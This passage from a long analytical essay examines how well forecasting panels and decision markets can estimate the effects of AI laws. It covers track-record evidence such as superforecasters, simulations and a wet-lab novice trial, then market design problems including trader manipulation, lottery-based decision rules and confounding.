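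Many of the conditions also weren't policies. The pairs that Metaculus offered at the launch included whether the US would go to war with China by 2035 if China's GDP overtook America's by 2030, and whether the Democrats would win the 2024 presidential election if the US defaulted on its debt. High scores on these would show that forecasters knew which events tend to go together.

In an analysis of all the AI forecasts on its platform, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions and rejects a critic's claim that this is close to chance. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, but answering 29% to every question in a set where 29% resolved yes would score about 0.206. The score alone therefore doesn't show that the forecasters had any skill, although Metaculus also says that they clearly beat naive baselines. The score also covers all kinds of yes-or-no questions together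 and doesn't measure how well anyone estimated the effect of a policy.

The best-known evidence for superforecasters has the same gap. Superforecasters came out of the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock that competed in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. According to Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions*, the project's combined forecasts beat those of a team of intelligence analysts and every rival team. But the questions were ones such as "Will the oil price exceed this threshold?" and "Will there be a change of regime in this country?". At a master class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock listed the first tournaments' achievements but said the tournaments were still "at least two-thirds short" of a mechanism that could guide policy with precision.

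People may be worse at estimating how outcomes would differ between conditions than at forecasting what will happen. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes Tetlock's earlier study of 284 experts, who made about 29,000 predictions. They were overconfident and had trouble beating simple statistical models. They were also biased in their own favour when reasoning about what would have happened if events had gone differently. An expert whose forecast fails can say that it nearly came true, or that it would have come true if leaders had chosen otherwise, and no result can refute either claim.

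Forecasts of rare disasters are also hard to score because one event can reverse the verdict on who was accurate. *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists did better on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. The researchers then recalculated the scores as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022, but a nuclear war would have eliminated it. Scores on a question about AI catastrophe by 2050 would be at least as sensitive to a single event.

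### Worlds that researchers can run twice

A computer simulation avoids the one-branch problem. Researchers can run a simulated world, go back to an earlier point, change one thing and run it again, repeating this until they can measure the effect of the change. To measure the difference between a 12% risk and an 18% risk with a standard error of one percentage point, they would need about 2,500 runs of each version. If the simulation is simple, this may take only an afternoon.

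IARPA used this idea in its FOCUS programme. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that when the agency set the programme up, there was little research on whether people's claims about what would have happened under different circumstances were accurate. Intelligence agencies depend on such claims whenever they draw lessons from a failure.

Quartz reports that four teams competed in the first round. The Good Judgment team consisted of superforecasters. Two contractors, Raytheon BBN and Charles River Analytics, entered their own teams, and students of intelligence analysis at Mercyhurst University were the control group. Raytheon recruited members of the public in Dayton, Ohio, kept those who did well enough on intelligence and personality tests, and took them through an eight-step process that alternated between individual and group work. Charles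 River Analytics' *The “What If” Continuum* values that company's project at $4.5 million.

The worlds were a pandemic, an ecosystem of competing species, a form of chess and the strategy game Civilization V, in which empires grow and fight. Over a year, 30 superforecasters answered 100 questions. For a typical Civilization question, the procedure was as follows:

1. The computer played a game against itself.
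2. The forecasters received a report on that game. One report had 57 pages and covered 500 turns, by the end of which the Inca were the strongest power.
3. The organisers named a change, such as the river around the Inca capital having dried up at the start.
4. The forecasters estimated how likely various outcomes would have been after the change.
5. The researchers compared these estimates with what happened when they ran the changed game many times.

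The superforecasters could also run 50 games of their own. One of them, Ezra Karger, began by counting how often empires reached various sizes in those games. Each game had six players, so he had 300 cases. Another, the retired pharmacist Elaine Rich, condensed the report to about 200 words before considering the river. The pandemic questions were the closest to public policy, since they were about how much closing the schools would help.

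Quartz presents the superforecasters as a success and credits their habit of combining general frequencies with the details of the case. IARPA says that hundreds of people took part in FOCUS, but its summary gives no accuracy figures. FOCUS is therefore good evidence that estimated effects can be scored, but much weaker evidence of how accurate they are.

A good result would also apply only partly to AI policy. The forecasters could run the same world 50 times before answering, but nobody can rerun history to see how AI developers react to an audit law. The forecasters also knew how the original game had ended, while Congress has to decide on a law before seeing what happens with or without it.

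The US military's research agency, DARPA, tried something similar with social scientists. Graziul, Belikov and colleagues (2022), in *Does big data serve policy?*, describe four simulated societies whose causes and effects the organisers hid from the research teams. Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues (2023) explain in *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* that the teams could collect data and run experiments, and that the organisers then judged how well the teams had worked out the causes, predicted events and prescribed actions. This exercise tested research methods with plenty of data, so it is further from what a forecasting panel does. The prescriptions are of interest because the organisers could check whether a recommended action worked.

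A newer, public simulation could be used to build a proper record of how accurate panels are. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. Forecasters read a report on the game at turn 60 and predict outcomes such as the size of a country's treasury 30 to 210 turns later. To create a policy question, the researchers copy the saved game, switch one country's government to a republic or give it 500 gold, and let the copy play on. Because they impose the change themselves, nothing in the game's history influences which country gets it, so they are scoring forecasts conditional on an intervention, which Pearl writes as "do".

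So far, only AI models have answered these intervention questions, and Lee and colleagues call the results demonstrations. Ten people answered 24 of the ordinary questions by dividing their probability among five ranges. Their average forecast had an error score of 0.154, where lower is better, while spreading the probability evenly over the ranges would have scored 0.152. The participants were members of the public given a long and demanding report, so the result doesn't show how well human forecasters in general would do. But it suggests that a panel would need training before it could usefully forecast the effects of interventions.

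Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not transfer to opponents who adapt. AI companies would adapt to an audit law, for instance by reclassifying incidents or looking for a friendlier auditor. A forecaster could predict Freeciv games very well without having to consider responses like these.

### Forecasts of randomised experiments

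Randomised experiments allow a similar check in the real world, because researchers measure a treatment's effect and forecasters can compare it with their earlier predictions.

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts and others to forecast how hard people would work at a simple task under 15 different schemes of payment and encouragement. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Accuracy did not vary with citations, academic rank or field. As a group, the experts predicted the size of the effects more accurately than the non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the 15 schemes. The ranking may matter more than the sizes to a legislator choosing among several bills.

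*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects that researchers had posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website for collecting forecasts of studies before the results are known. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts between 2020 and 2024, and results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters on average expected treatments to work better than they did, but the average forecast was still "quite predictive" of the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, though experts in the relevant field did no better than the rest. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate, so a committee hearing evidence on the audit law shouldn't give extra weight to the most confident witness.

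*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists' predictions were never reliably better than those of simple rules and models, and were often worse. The scientists, too, overestimated how well interventions work.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose forecasters predict the effects of three programmes, in percentage points (the figures are invented):

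| Programme | Forecast effect | Actual effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 3 |

The forecasts rank the programmes correctly and are perfectly correlated with the results. But their average squared error is 16.7, compared with 4.7 for predicting that no programme has any effect. If the government can fund only one programme, it should follow the forecasters and choose C. If a programme is worth its cost only when it achieves at least five points, the forecasters will recommend B and C, but the government should fund none of the programmes.

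Forecasters don't always rank interventions correctly either. In 2021, Katherine Milkman and colleagues published a "megastudy", which tests many interventions at once on the same population. Theirs tested programmes meant to get members of a gym chain to exercise more, and outside judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

This is the best evidence on whether people can forecast effects, but the effects in these experiments are unlike those of an AI law. Most of the experiments concern what individuals do within a short time, and forecasters can draw on many similar earlier experiments. A national AI law applies to a handful of companies all at once, the companies respond to it and to each other, and the main outcome to forecast is a rare disaster.

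The optimism probably carries over, since people imagining a policy tend to imagine it working as intended. That would be a reason to discount some of the forecasts in the previous section, such as the fall from 21% to 12% in the risk of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks under "pragmatic" efforts. Nobody knows how large the discount should be, because there are no past AI laws with measured effects from which to calculate it.

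A small trial could start to build this record. If a regulator chose at random which developers to audit first, as suggested earlier, a panel could forecast how many additional serious faults the audited developers would fix within a year, compared with those not yet audited. The result would show how accurately the panel had predicted the audits' effect on fixes, but not how accurately it could predict their effect on the chance of a disaster.

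### Novices in a wet laboratory

The nearest thing to such a test for AI is Active Site's trial with 153 novices, described in the previous section. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to forecast the share of people in each group who would complete all three core laboratory tasks, before anyone on the panel knew the results. These are the median forecasts:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Difference, in points |
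| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The 30 biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. (The differences are between medians, with the drawbacks mentioned earlier, which is how the whole panel can show a bigger difference than either group in the table.)

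The superforecasters came much closer than the virologists in both columns, even though virologists know what the work involves. But they expected language models to double the success rate, which was slightly lower with models than without. Their predicted increase of eight percentage points was hardly better than the virologists' ten. In proportional terms they were further off, because the virologists expected models to raise the success rate by only a third. If Active Site had studied only the novices using the internet without models, the superforecasters' forecast of 8% against an actual 6.6% would have looked excellent, and readers might have trusted them on the effect of adding models.

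The measurement is rough because the percentages correspond to only about four successes among the people with models and five among those without. A standard calculation puts the true difference anywhere between about ten points worse and seven points better with models. The superforecasters' forecast of an eight-point improvement is just outside that range, and the whole panel's forecast of fifteen points is well outside it.

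This one trial does not show that superforecasters are generally better judges of this subject. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups' forecasts, although the groups kept the same order in more than three quarters of the random resamples of the panel. The results were low, so the lowest forecasts were the most accurate. A group that is sceptical about everything would have done well here but badly on the written virology test, where models improved faster than most forecasters expected.

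The trial's result was a large surprise, but it moved beliefs about epidemics less than one might expect. The panel's median forecast for 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, as noted in the previous section. Parry and colleagues also looked at the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median started lower, at 0.18%, and fell to 0.10%. Both figures are well within the range of the whole panel's forecasts, so the people who best predicted how novices would do in a laboratory had only slightly different views about epidemics.

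The forecasters did come to agree more. The middle half of their initial forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. Three months later the range was much narrower, but by then they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results. Seeing each other's forecasts could have brought them closer together without making them more accurate.

In the second survey, Parry and colleagues asked the panel to imagine that Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and that 25% of the novices with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. The median forecast of the probability of an outbreak in 2028 was then 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if the new trial again found that only 5% succeeded with models. So the forecast risk slightly more than doubled when the success rate with models was five times as high.

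A law that kept novices from getting this help might cut the risk by less than half. The forecast is conditional on a piece of news, and that news would be evidence of more than how well novices do. Models that can guide a beginner through cell culture can probably also help a trained biologist or someone working for a government. Some of the extra 0.4 points may come from those people, and a law aimed at novices wouldn't reduce that part of the risk.

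The trial also didn't test safeguards. To find out what the models could do, Active Site gave participants some models whose biosecurity safeguards had been removed for the experiment. The effect of a law on safeguards depends partly on how many people can get models without them, which the trial couldn't measure.

A different trial could test how well a panel forecasts the effect of safeguards, which Congress can influence, on amateurs' laboratory work. The panel would forecast novices' success rates with and without safeguards, and researchers would then randomly give some novices models with safeguards and others the same models without them. Estimating how that effect would change the number of epidemics would still require judgement, and nobody yet has a record of accuracy on such estimates.

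## Designing a decision market and paying its traders

The organiser of a decision market has to set its rules before it opens, because traders will work out from the rules how to make money, and under some rules they can profit by getting the worse policy adopted. An organiser who puts paired questions to a panel can decide later what to do with the answers.

Suppose a government has promised to enact one of two laws. One is the audit law, and the other is a licensing law, which would make developers get permission before training their largest models. Either law succeeds if no major AI harm event happens by the end of 2031. (The choice is invented, as are all the prices and probabilities that follow.)

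### What the organiser has to settle

The options must cover everything the government might do, and the government must be able to choose only one. If it could also pass both laws or neither, the market needs four options, and the same traders have to price twice as many contracts. Every contract must measure the same outcome, or the prices aren't comparable. An earlier indicator, such as the number of serious incidents in 2029, would free traders' money sooner, but it has the drawbacks described for panels.

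The government normally applies its rule to the closing prices, so whoever trades last has the most influence. Using the average price over the final week instead would force a manipulator to maintain a false price for days while others trade against it. The government should choose as soon as trading ends, because news that arrives between the end of trading and the decision brings back Hanson's decision selection bias.

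Deciding who may trade is hard. Employees of AI developers may know about incidents that nobody has reported, and banning them from trading would keep that knowledge out of the market. But their employers have a stake in which law passes and can influence whether harm occurs. A trader who holds contracts that pay out after a disaster has at least a small reason to be careless.

Someone also has to fund the traders' profits. If traders deal only with each other, one trader's gain is another's loss, so an expert has little to gain unless less informed traders take part. A sponsor who wants the forecasts can pay for them instead.

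Finally, the organiser needs a decision rule, and the obvious one is to enact the law with the higher price. The problems below arise even if the organiser calls the prices "advice", because traders have a reason to distort any price they expect to sway the choice.

### A market maker with a limited loss

A sponsor's money usually goes into an automated market maker, a program that trades with anyone at a price set by a formula. The standard formula is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, use as the basis for a more elaborate market. Let *s* be the number of contracts sold that pay $1 if the law succeeds, and *f* the number that pay $1 if it fails. The program keeps track of

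*C* = *b* ln(e^(*s*/*b*) + e^(*f*/*b*)),

and charges each trader the amount by which the trade raises *C*. The price of one more success contract is then

e^(*s*/*b*) / (e^(*s*/*b*) + e^(*f*/*b*)).

The organiser chooses *b*, which determines how much money it takes to move the price.

Suppose *b* is $1,000 and nobody has traded yet, so a success contract costs 50 cents. A pessimist buys 847 failure contracts for $511, which lowers the price of a success contract to 30 cents. An optimist then buys 1,946 success contracts for $1,030, which raises it to 75 cents. If the government enacts the law and the law succeeds, the pessimist loses $511 and the optimist collects $1,946, a profit of $916. The pessimist's loss covers part of that profit, and the sponsor pays the rest, about $405.

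Each trader's profit is *b* times the natural logarithm of the new price divided by the old price, using the prices for the outcome that occurs. For the optimist, that is 1,000 × ln(0.75/0.30), or $916. Like the Brier score, this logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule.

In the sum of these payments, the intermediate prices cancel and only the opening and closing prices remain. If the market opens at 50 cents, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln 2, or $693 here, however many people trade. If it opens at 30 cents, the maximum is $1,204, because traders could correct a larger error. A sponsor who wants experts to spend weeks on the question has to raise *b*, which raises the maximum loss in proportion.

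The incentive to be honest applies to one trade at a time. Chen, Kash and colleagues call this property myopic incentive compatibility in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. A trader who plans to trade repeatedly may first push the price the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then profit by correcting the price.

A market can also use the Brier score from the opening section, paying each trader the amount by which a trade lowers it. If the true chance of success is *q*, and a trader moves the price from *p* to *r*, the expected payment is

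(*p* − *q*)² − (*r* − *q*)².

This is easier to work with by hand, so the remaining examples use it.

### How the worse law wins

Suppose the audit law has a true 0.80 chance of success and its contract trades at 0.80. The licensing law has a true 0.75 chance of success, but its contract trades at 0.30. One trader knows both true figures and will trade last. The government will enact the law whose contract has the higher price, and the organiser will cancel all trades on the other.

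If the trader honestly moves the licensing price from 0.30 to 0.75, the audit law still wins, so the organiser cancels the licensing trades and the trader earns nothing for correcting a 45-point error.

If the trader moves the licensing price to 0.81 instead, the licensing law wins and the trade counts. The expected payment is

(0.30 − 0.75)² − (0.81 − 0.75)² = 0.2025 − 0.0036 = 0.1989.

The government enacts the worse law, and the trader gets nearly the full reward for accuracy.

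Even if another trader with the same knowledge could still trade, they would have no financial reason to undo this. Moving the licensing price back to 0.75 would restore the audit law and cancel the correcting trade, so the trader would earn nothing. Moving it to just above 0.80 would earn a little, but the licensing law would still win. Raising the audit price above 0.81 would get the better law enacted, but the trader would expect a small loss. The final prices would also look accurate, because one is exactly right and the other is only six points too high.

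The trader could instead correct the licensing price honestly and push the audit price down to 0.74. The licensing law is again chosen and the organiser cancels the audit trades, so the false forecast costs the trader nothing and the trader expects the full 0.2025. This lie is less stable, because a later trader could profit by raising the audit price back to 0.80.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in 2010. Chen and colleagues report that Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can make honest forecasting the best strategy for every trader if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast.

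The market also fails to pay for bad news about the favourite. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's true chance is only 1/3. If she reports this, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance at all, the company goes ahead with solar, and she collects for having predicted that it would probably lose money. (Her expected payment is 2/9 on the paper's scale, or 1/9 on the one used here.)

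An employee who knows that auditors are missing serious faults would be in the same position. Her information should stop the government from passing the audit law, but the market would pay her only if the law passed anyway.

### Giving every option a chance

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen and colleagues fix the payments by having the government choose a law through a lottery that gives every law some chance. The organiser then divides each payment by the chance that the chosen law had of being picked, so payments for an unlikely law are large but rare.

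To see why this works, let *d* be the chance that the lottery picks the audit law, and let *g* and *h* be the expected improvements in the Brier score that a trader makes in the audit and licensing markets. The expected payment is

*d* × *g*/*d* + (1 − *d*) × *h*/(1 − *d*) = *g* + *h*.

Each law's chance of being chosen cancels out of the trader's expected payout. On average, the trader earns as much as in two ordinary prediction markets that both pay out, and can't gain by changing which law is chosen.

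| What the trader does | Highest price wins | Lottery with adjusted payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves licensing to 0.75 | 0 | 0.2025 |
| Moves licensing to 0.81 | 0.1989 | 0.1989 |
| Moves licensing to 0.75 and audit to 0.74 | 0.2025 | 0.1989 |

With the lottery, traders earn the most by being honest, and each lie reduces their earnings by 0.0036. They don't need to know each law's exact chance of being picked, which can depend on the closing prices, as long as they trust that every law has some chance.

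No payment formula can avoid the lottery altogether. Suppose the licensing law has no chance of being picked, and two traders agree about the audit law but disagree about licensing. Any pair of forecasts, one for each law, has the same expected payment for both traders, because only the audit law can produce a result and they agree about that law. The payments therefore can't give each trader a strict reason to report their own view of licensing.

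### What a 5% chance costs

Suppose the less favoured law gets a 5% chance. The organiser then multiplies payments for trades on it by 20. If the sponsor pays $100,000 for each full point of improvement in the Brier score, the honest trader who moves licensing from 0.30 to 0.75 faces these results:

| What happens | Chance | Payment to the trader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lottery picks the audit law | 95% | 0 |
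| It picks licensing, which succeeds | 3.75% | +$855,000 |
| It picks licensing, which fails | 1.25% | −$945,000 |

The average profit is $20,250, which matches the 0.2025 in the previous table. But the trader has to deposit $945,000 to cover the possible loss. If the market stays open for six months and the money could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the lost interest is $18,900, nearly all the average profit. The organiser could fix this by paying interest on deposits. But the theory also assumes that traders care only about their average profit, and few experts on AI policy would accept a one in eighty chance of losing almost a million dollars.

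The sponsor has to keep $855,000 ready for this trade. Chen and colleagues give a rule for setting the odds to fit a budget. For each law, the organiser divides the largest unadjusted payment by the budget to find the smallest chance the sponsor can afford, then gives all the remaining probability to the favourite. The largest unadjusted payment on licensing is $42,750, so a budget of $855,000 allows a 5% chance. A 1% chance would require $4.275 million. As the chance approaches zero, the possible loss grows without limit.

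On average, the lottery does the public little harm when the laws are about equally good. A 5% chance of enacting a law that is five percentage points less likely to succeed lowers the chance of success by a quarter of a point, whereas a successful lie lowers it by the full five points. But if licensing's actual chance of success were only 0.30, the lottery would lower the overall chance by 2.5 points. The list must therefore include only laws that the government would be willing to enact.

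The larger problem is that people may not believe the promise. One time in twenty, ministers would have to pass a law that traders in their own market had rated worse. Chen and colleagues doubt that even a manager hiring a programmer would keep such a promise. Hudson (2024) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they will act.

If traders doubt the lottery, lying again earns them more than honest trading. Suppose they think the stated 5% chance is really 1%, because ministers would usually avoid honouring the result. An honest correction to the licensing price is then worth a fifth as much, about 0.04, while pushing the price to 0.81, which makes licensing the favourite, is worth about 0.21.

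Always choosing the option with the best forecast may do less damage in practice than theory suggests. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated markets in which simple learning programs saw a ball drawn from one of two urns, then forecast whether each urn was the desirable kind. When a lottery chose the urn with the better forecast 90% of the time, the programs learned to forecast accurately, but the decision maker lost out because the lottery sometimes chose the worse urn.

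When the decision maker always chose the urn with the highest forecast, a single program usually still learned to forecast honestly, though in some runs it learned to understate the rival urn's forecast. When three programs forecast in turn, the first exaggerated and took most of the reward. The other two corrected it, and the final forecasts were fairly accurate. These programs learned by small adjustments, which made profitable lies hard to find, but a person could read about the trick and use it right away.

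### Contracts in place of scores

Many traders would rather buy a contract than report probabilities and accept an open-ended debt. In Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, a contract on a law's success pays $1 divided by the law's chance of being picked. With a 5% chance, a licensing contract pays $20 if the government enacts the law and it succeeds, and otherwise nothing. It might still cost 30 cents. To someone who thinks the law has a 0.75 chance of success, it is worth

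0.05 × 0.75 × $20 = 75 cents.

On average, traders earn the same as under the scoring rule, but they face different risks. Buyers can never lose more than they paid, so the organiser needs no deposits from them. However, buyers get no refund if the government passes the other law, so buyers of licensing contracts will lose their whole stake at least 95% of the time.

The sponsor no longer knows its maximum loss in advance. Traders can buy as many contracts as they like, and even after the price reaches 99 cents, each further contract brings in less than a dollar and may require the sponsor to pay $20.

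Wang and Pfeiffer describe two ways to limit this. The organiser can allow traders only to sell contracts to the market maker. The sponsor then pays everything up front, but traders owe money if their contracts pay out, so deposits become necessary again. Alternatively, outside insurers can take on the risk from the lottery. An insurer sells equal numbers of success and failure contracts on a law, keeps the money if the lottery doesn't select that law, and pays out if it does. This doesn't make the lottery more acceptable to ministers, but the bet should be easier to place than most others in this market because its odds are known and it requires no opinion about AI.

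### Forecasting something other than the result

The lottery is necessary because traders' payments depend on what happens after the choice. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) avoids the lottery by having traders forecast a proxy, a piece of evidence that already exists when the government chooses. The choice can't affect their payments, so the government can always take the best option.

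For example, a government could secretly commission an expert review of one of the two laws, picked at random. Traders would forecast, for each law, the chance that a review of it would be favourable. Suppose a review is favourable with probability 2/3 if the law would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail, the reliability that Wang and Pfeiffer use in their simulations. A trader who gives the audit law a 0.80 chance of success should put the chance of a favourable review at

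0.80 × 2/3 + 0.20 × 1/3 = 60%.

For licensing, at 0.75, the answer is about 58.3%. The government can recover 0.80 and 0.75 by tripling each percentage and subtracting one. It can open the review and pay the traders straight away instead of waiting until 2031.

The five-point difference between the laws has shrunk to 1.7 points, so small errors in the forecasts matter three times as much. The government also has to know how reliable the reviewers are. If they are right three quarters of the time but the government thinks they are right two thirds of the time, it will read the audit forecast as a 0.95 chance of success. It would still rank the two laws in the same order, provided that the reviewers judge both equally well. Wang and Pfeiffer's simulated decision maker learns how to read the forecasts over many rounds, but no country will pass enough AI laws to learn this way.

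The design also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the traders'. If the two groups share an error, the design rewards traders for repeating it, as reciprocal scoring does.

A government with no evidence of its own can get the proxy from someone else. It could have the traders forecast an adviser's report, and give the adviser a reason to report honestly by paying them a share of the benefit from the decision. Or it could score two people on whether their reports agree, using their answers to similar earlier questions to penalise pairs who would agree regardless of the facts. This method also allows payment before the outcome is known. Both methods fail if the people supplying the proxy collude with the traders, which would be hard to prevent among AI policy experts because many of them know each other.

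### Paying for a recommendation

A government could consult one expert instead of running a market. But if it asks for forecasts on two laws and scores only the forecast for the one it enacts, the expert has a reason to steer it towards the law with the more predictable result. The expert would expect the same score from a law certain to end in disaster as from one certain to prevent it. Hudson retells an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one option has a 50% chance of a good outcome and the other 25%. An honest expert gets the first option chosen and has an expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). An expert who claims that the first option has only a 20% chance gets the second chosen and has an expected score of 0.1875.

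The expert has no such motive if the payment depends on the result. Suppose the government asks only which law to pass and pays $100,000 if there is no major harm event by the end of 2031. The expert expects $80,000 from recommending the audit law and $75,000 from recommending licensing, so the honest recommendation pays best. The government can always follow that recommendation, with no lottery. Chen and colleagues' 2014 article shows exactly which decision makers can use such a scheme. They include anyone who ranks options by an expected value, such as the probability of success.

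But honesty is worth only $5,000 to this expert. A company that would gain $10 million from the licensing law could easily pay the expert more than $5,000 to give the opposite advice. The bonus would have to be $200 million to make honesty worth $10 million, and most of that money would reward the expert for things that would have gone well anyway.

Hudson also points out that the decision maker has to state in advance how much each outcome is worth. That is simple when the only outcome is whether a harm event happens, but much harder once the government also cares about costs, privacy and lost innovation. A recommendation gives a legislator no probabilities to weigh against those other concerns. It also uses only one person's knowledge. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) call it an open question how to pay several advisers whose recommendations may conflict.

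Hudson's own proposal is to ask two experts for forecasts and pay each one their own score minus the other's. The government acts on the more optimistic forecast for each law. An expert no longer gains by steering the choice towards a predictable law, because that improves the rival's score as well. If one expert says 0.81 for licensing and the other honestly says 0.75, the government chooses licensing, but the exaggerating expert expects to pay the honest one 0.0036. If both exaggerate, either can gain by telling the truth.

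The proof assumes both experts know the true probabilities. Two economists with the same data might come close to that, but people usually set up a market because they think traders know different things.

### Traders with something else at stake

AI developers care which law passes for reasons beyond their trading payments, and only the last version of the bribe example allows for this. When the organiser cancels trades on the losing law, a developer that dislikes audits can push the audit price from 0.80 to 0.74, and pays nothing if the push makes the audit law lose. With the lottery and adjusted payments, the same push has an expected cost of 0.0036 points, or $360 at $100,000 a point, which is negligible for a company with millions at stake.

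Other traders could earn the same $360 by restoring the price, but the developer could repeat the trade or wait until the last minute. An organiser could make the lie unprofitable by raising the payments, but the scale would have to be $2.5 billion a point if passing the licensing law were worth $10 million to the developer and pushing the price raised the law's chance of passing from 5% to 95%.

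Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, give participants a way to act on their preferences that is separate from their forecasts. Participants first forecast how each option would affect people not taking part. They then buy votes, whose total cost rises with the square of the number bought, and the organiser shares out the proceeds. A lottery weighted towards the option with the most support makes the choice, where support includes both the votes and the forecast effects on those people. Payments for forecasts are adjusted for the lottery, as in Chen and colleagues' design.

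Monroe and Waggoner prove that, with two options, the expected result gets closer to the best possible one as the total benefit grows relative to the largest stake any participant has. The forecasts are nearly honest, because distorting them by a large amount would cost more than anyone could gain. The guarantee is weakest when a few participants have very large stakes, as the leading developers would in a vote on AI licensing. A legislature would also have to let those companies buy votes.

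## Whether a market that makes the decision can measure effects

Suppose the government commits to enacting whichever law has the higher closing price. An alarming incident or a nervous minister can then affect the choice only by moving the prices, which seems to remove the usual confounders. In June 2025 Dynomight argued that the traders' own knowledge becomes a confounder instead. Hanson replied that this is a minor flaw that a careful organiser can avoid.

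### Why being chosen is news

Dynomight starts with the example of a bent coin. Suppose (the figures are invented) that it lands heads either 20% or 60% of the time, and a trader thinks the two equally likely. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents. But suppose the seller will scan the coin after the sale, flip it only if heads is more likely than tails, and otherwise refund the price. The seller will then flip the coin only if its chance of heads is 60%, so the contract is worth 60 cents, even though the trader's opinion of the coin hasn't changed.

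Other traders can do the scanner's job less reliably. Suppose the seller flips the coin if the contract closes above 50 cents. Because some traders know something about the coin, this happens 70% of the time with the better coin and 30% of the time with the worse one. A coin that gets flipped then has a 70% chance of being the better one, and the contract is worth

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48 cents.

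In the same way, someone who buys a contract on the audit law collects only if that law wins, and a win suggests that other traders found something good about it. The buyer therefore pays for the law's value *given that it wins*, which is higher than its value if someone imposed it.

One reader objected that if everybody reasoned this way, the price would rise without anyone having learned anything. The objection holds if all the traders have the same information, in which case the coin contract stays at 40 cents. Dynomight answers that traders know different things, which is the reason for running a market.

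Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout formula solves the problem as long as the organiser cancels bets on options with low prices. The proof resembles the argument in the previous section about two traders who agree about the winning law but disagree about the losing one.

### Two coins and a test market

Dynomight's main example uses two coins. Everyone knows that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract for heads, and refund all trades on the other coin. Anyone who had to pick a coin now should pick A.

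But suppose traders will learn before trading ends whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise to nearly $1, the organiser will flip it, and the contracts will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A, and B's buyers will get their money back. Someone who buys B at 90 cents therefore can't lose, so B trades far above A.

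Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, ran this market and announced the truth about B 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, the price of B soon reached 90%. Another user opened extra markets on the two coins to see if they would close the gap, but the gap remained.

Traders may have stopped at 90% because they weren't sure that the right coin would win. Hanson models this market with an error rate α, the chance that the organiser ends up flipping the wrong coin. If α is the same whichever way B lands, the price of B should be

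0.59(1 − α) / (0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α),

which is 90 cents when α is about 14%. Traders may also have had better uses for their play money.

The test confirmed that prices before the announcement did not measure the effect of flipping coin B, which everyone knew had a 59% chance of landing heads. It did not show the market choosing the wrong coin. Dynomight acknowledges that the prices were right by the close, after the truth had been announced.

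The newsletter article treats the example as an abuse that designers should guard against, like gerrymandering, rather than a fundamental flaw. It objects that real traders never know the odds exactly, and that the example needs a revelation just before the choice. The exact odds don't matter much, since traders need only believe that they may soon learn more about one option than about the other. And governments often receive news just before a decision. For example, the results of a pilot study of audits could easily arrive in the week before a vote.

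### When the wrong option wins

Several readers of Dynomight's argument said that a decision market needs only to rank the options correctly, even if its prices are wrong. One gave the example of a market in cancer treatments that includes amputating the left leg, which is the best treatment only if certain tests give a result that has a 1% chance. Traders can safely bid up the amputation contract while it is far behind, because they will get refunds unless the tests give that result, so its price will be much too high. But a trader whose own purchase would put amputation in the lead can't treat that lead as evidence that someone else has seen good test results. With five minutes to go, anyone who has accidentally pushed a bad option into first place should sell.

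This reasoning holds if no new information can come out after the trade, but in Dynomight's second version of the coin market, it can. The organiser draws a number from 1 to 30 every day. On a 1, trading stops at once and the organiser flips the coin with the higher price. On a 2, the organiser reveals the truth about B. Nothing happens on any other number. Since 1 and 2 are equally likely, there is an even chance that the truth comes out before trading stops.

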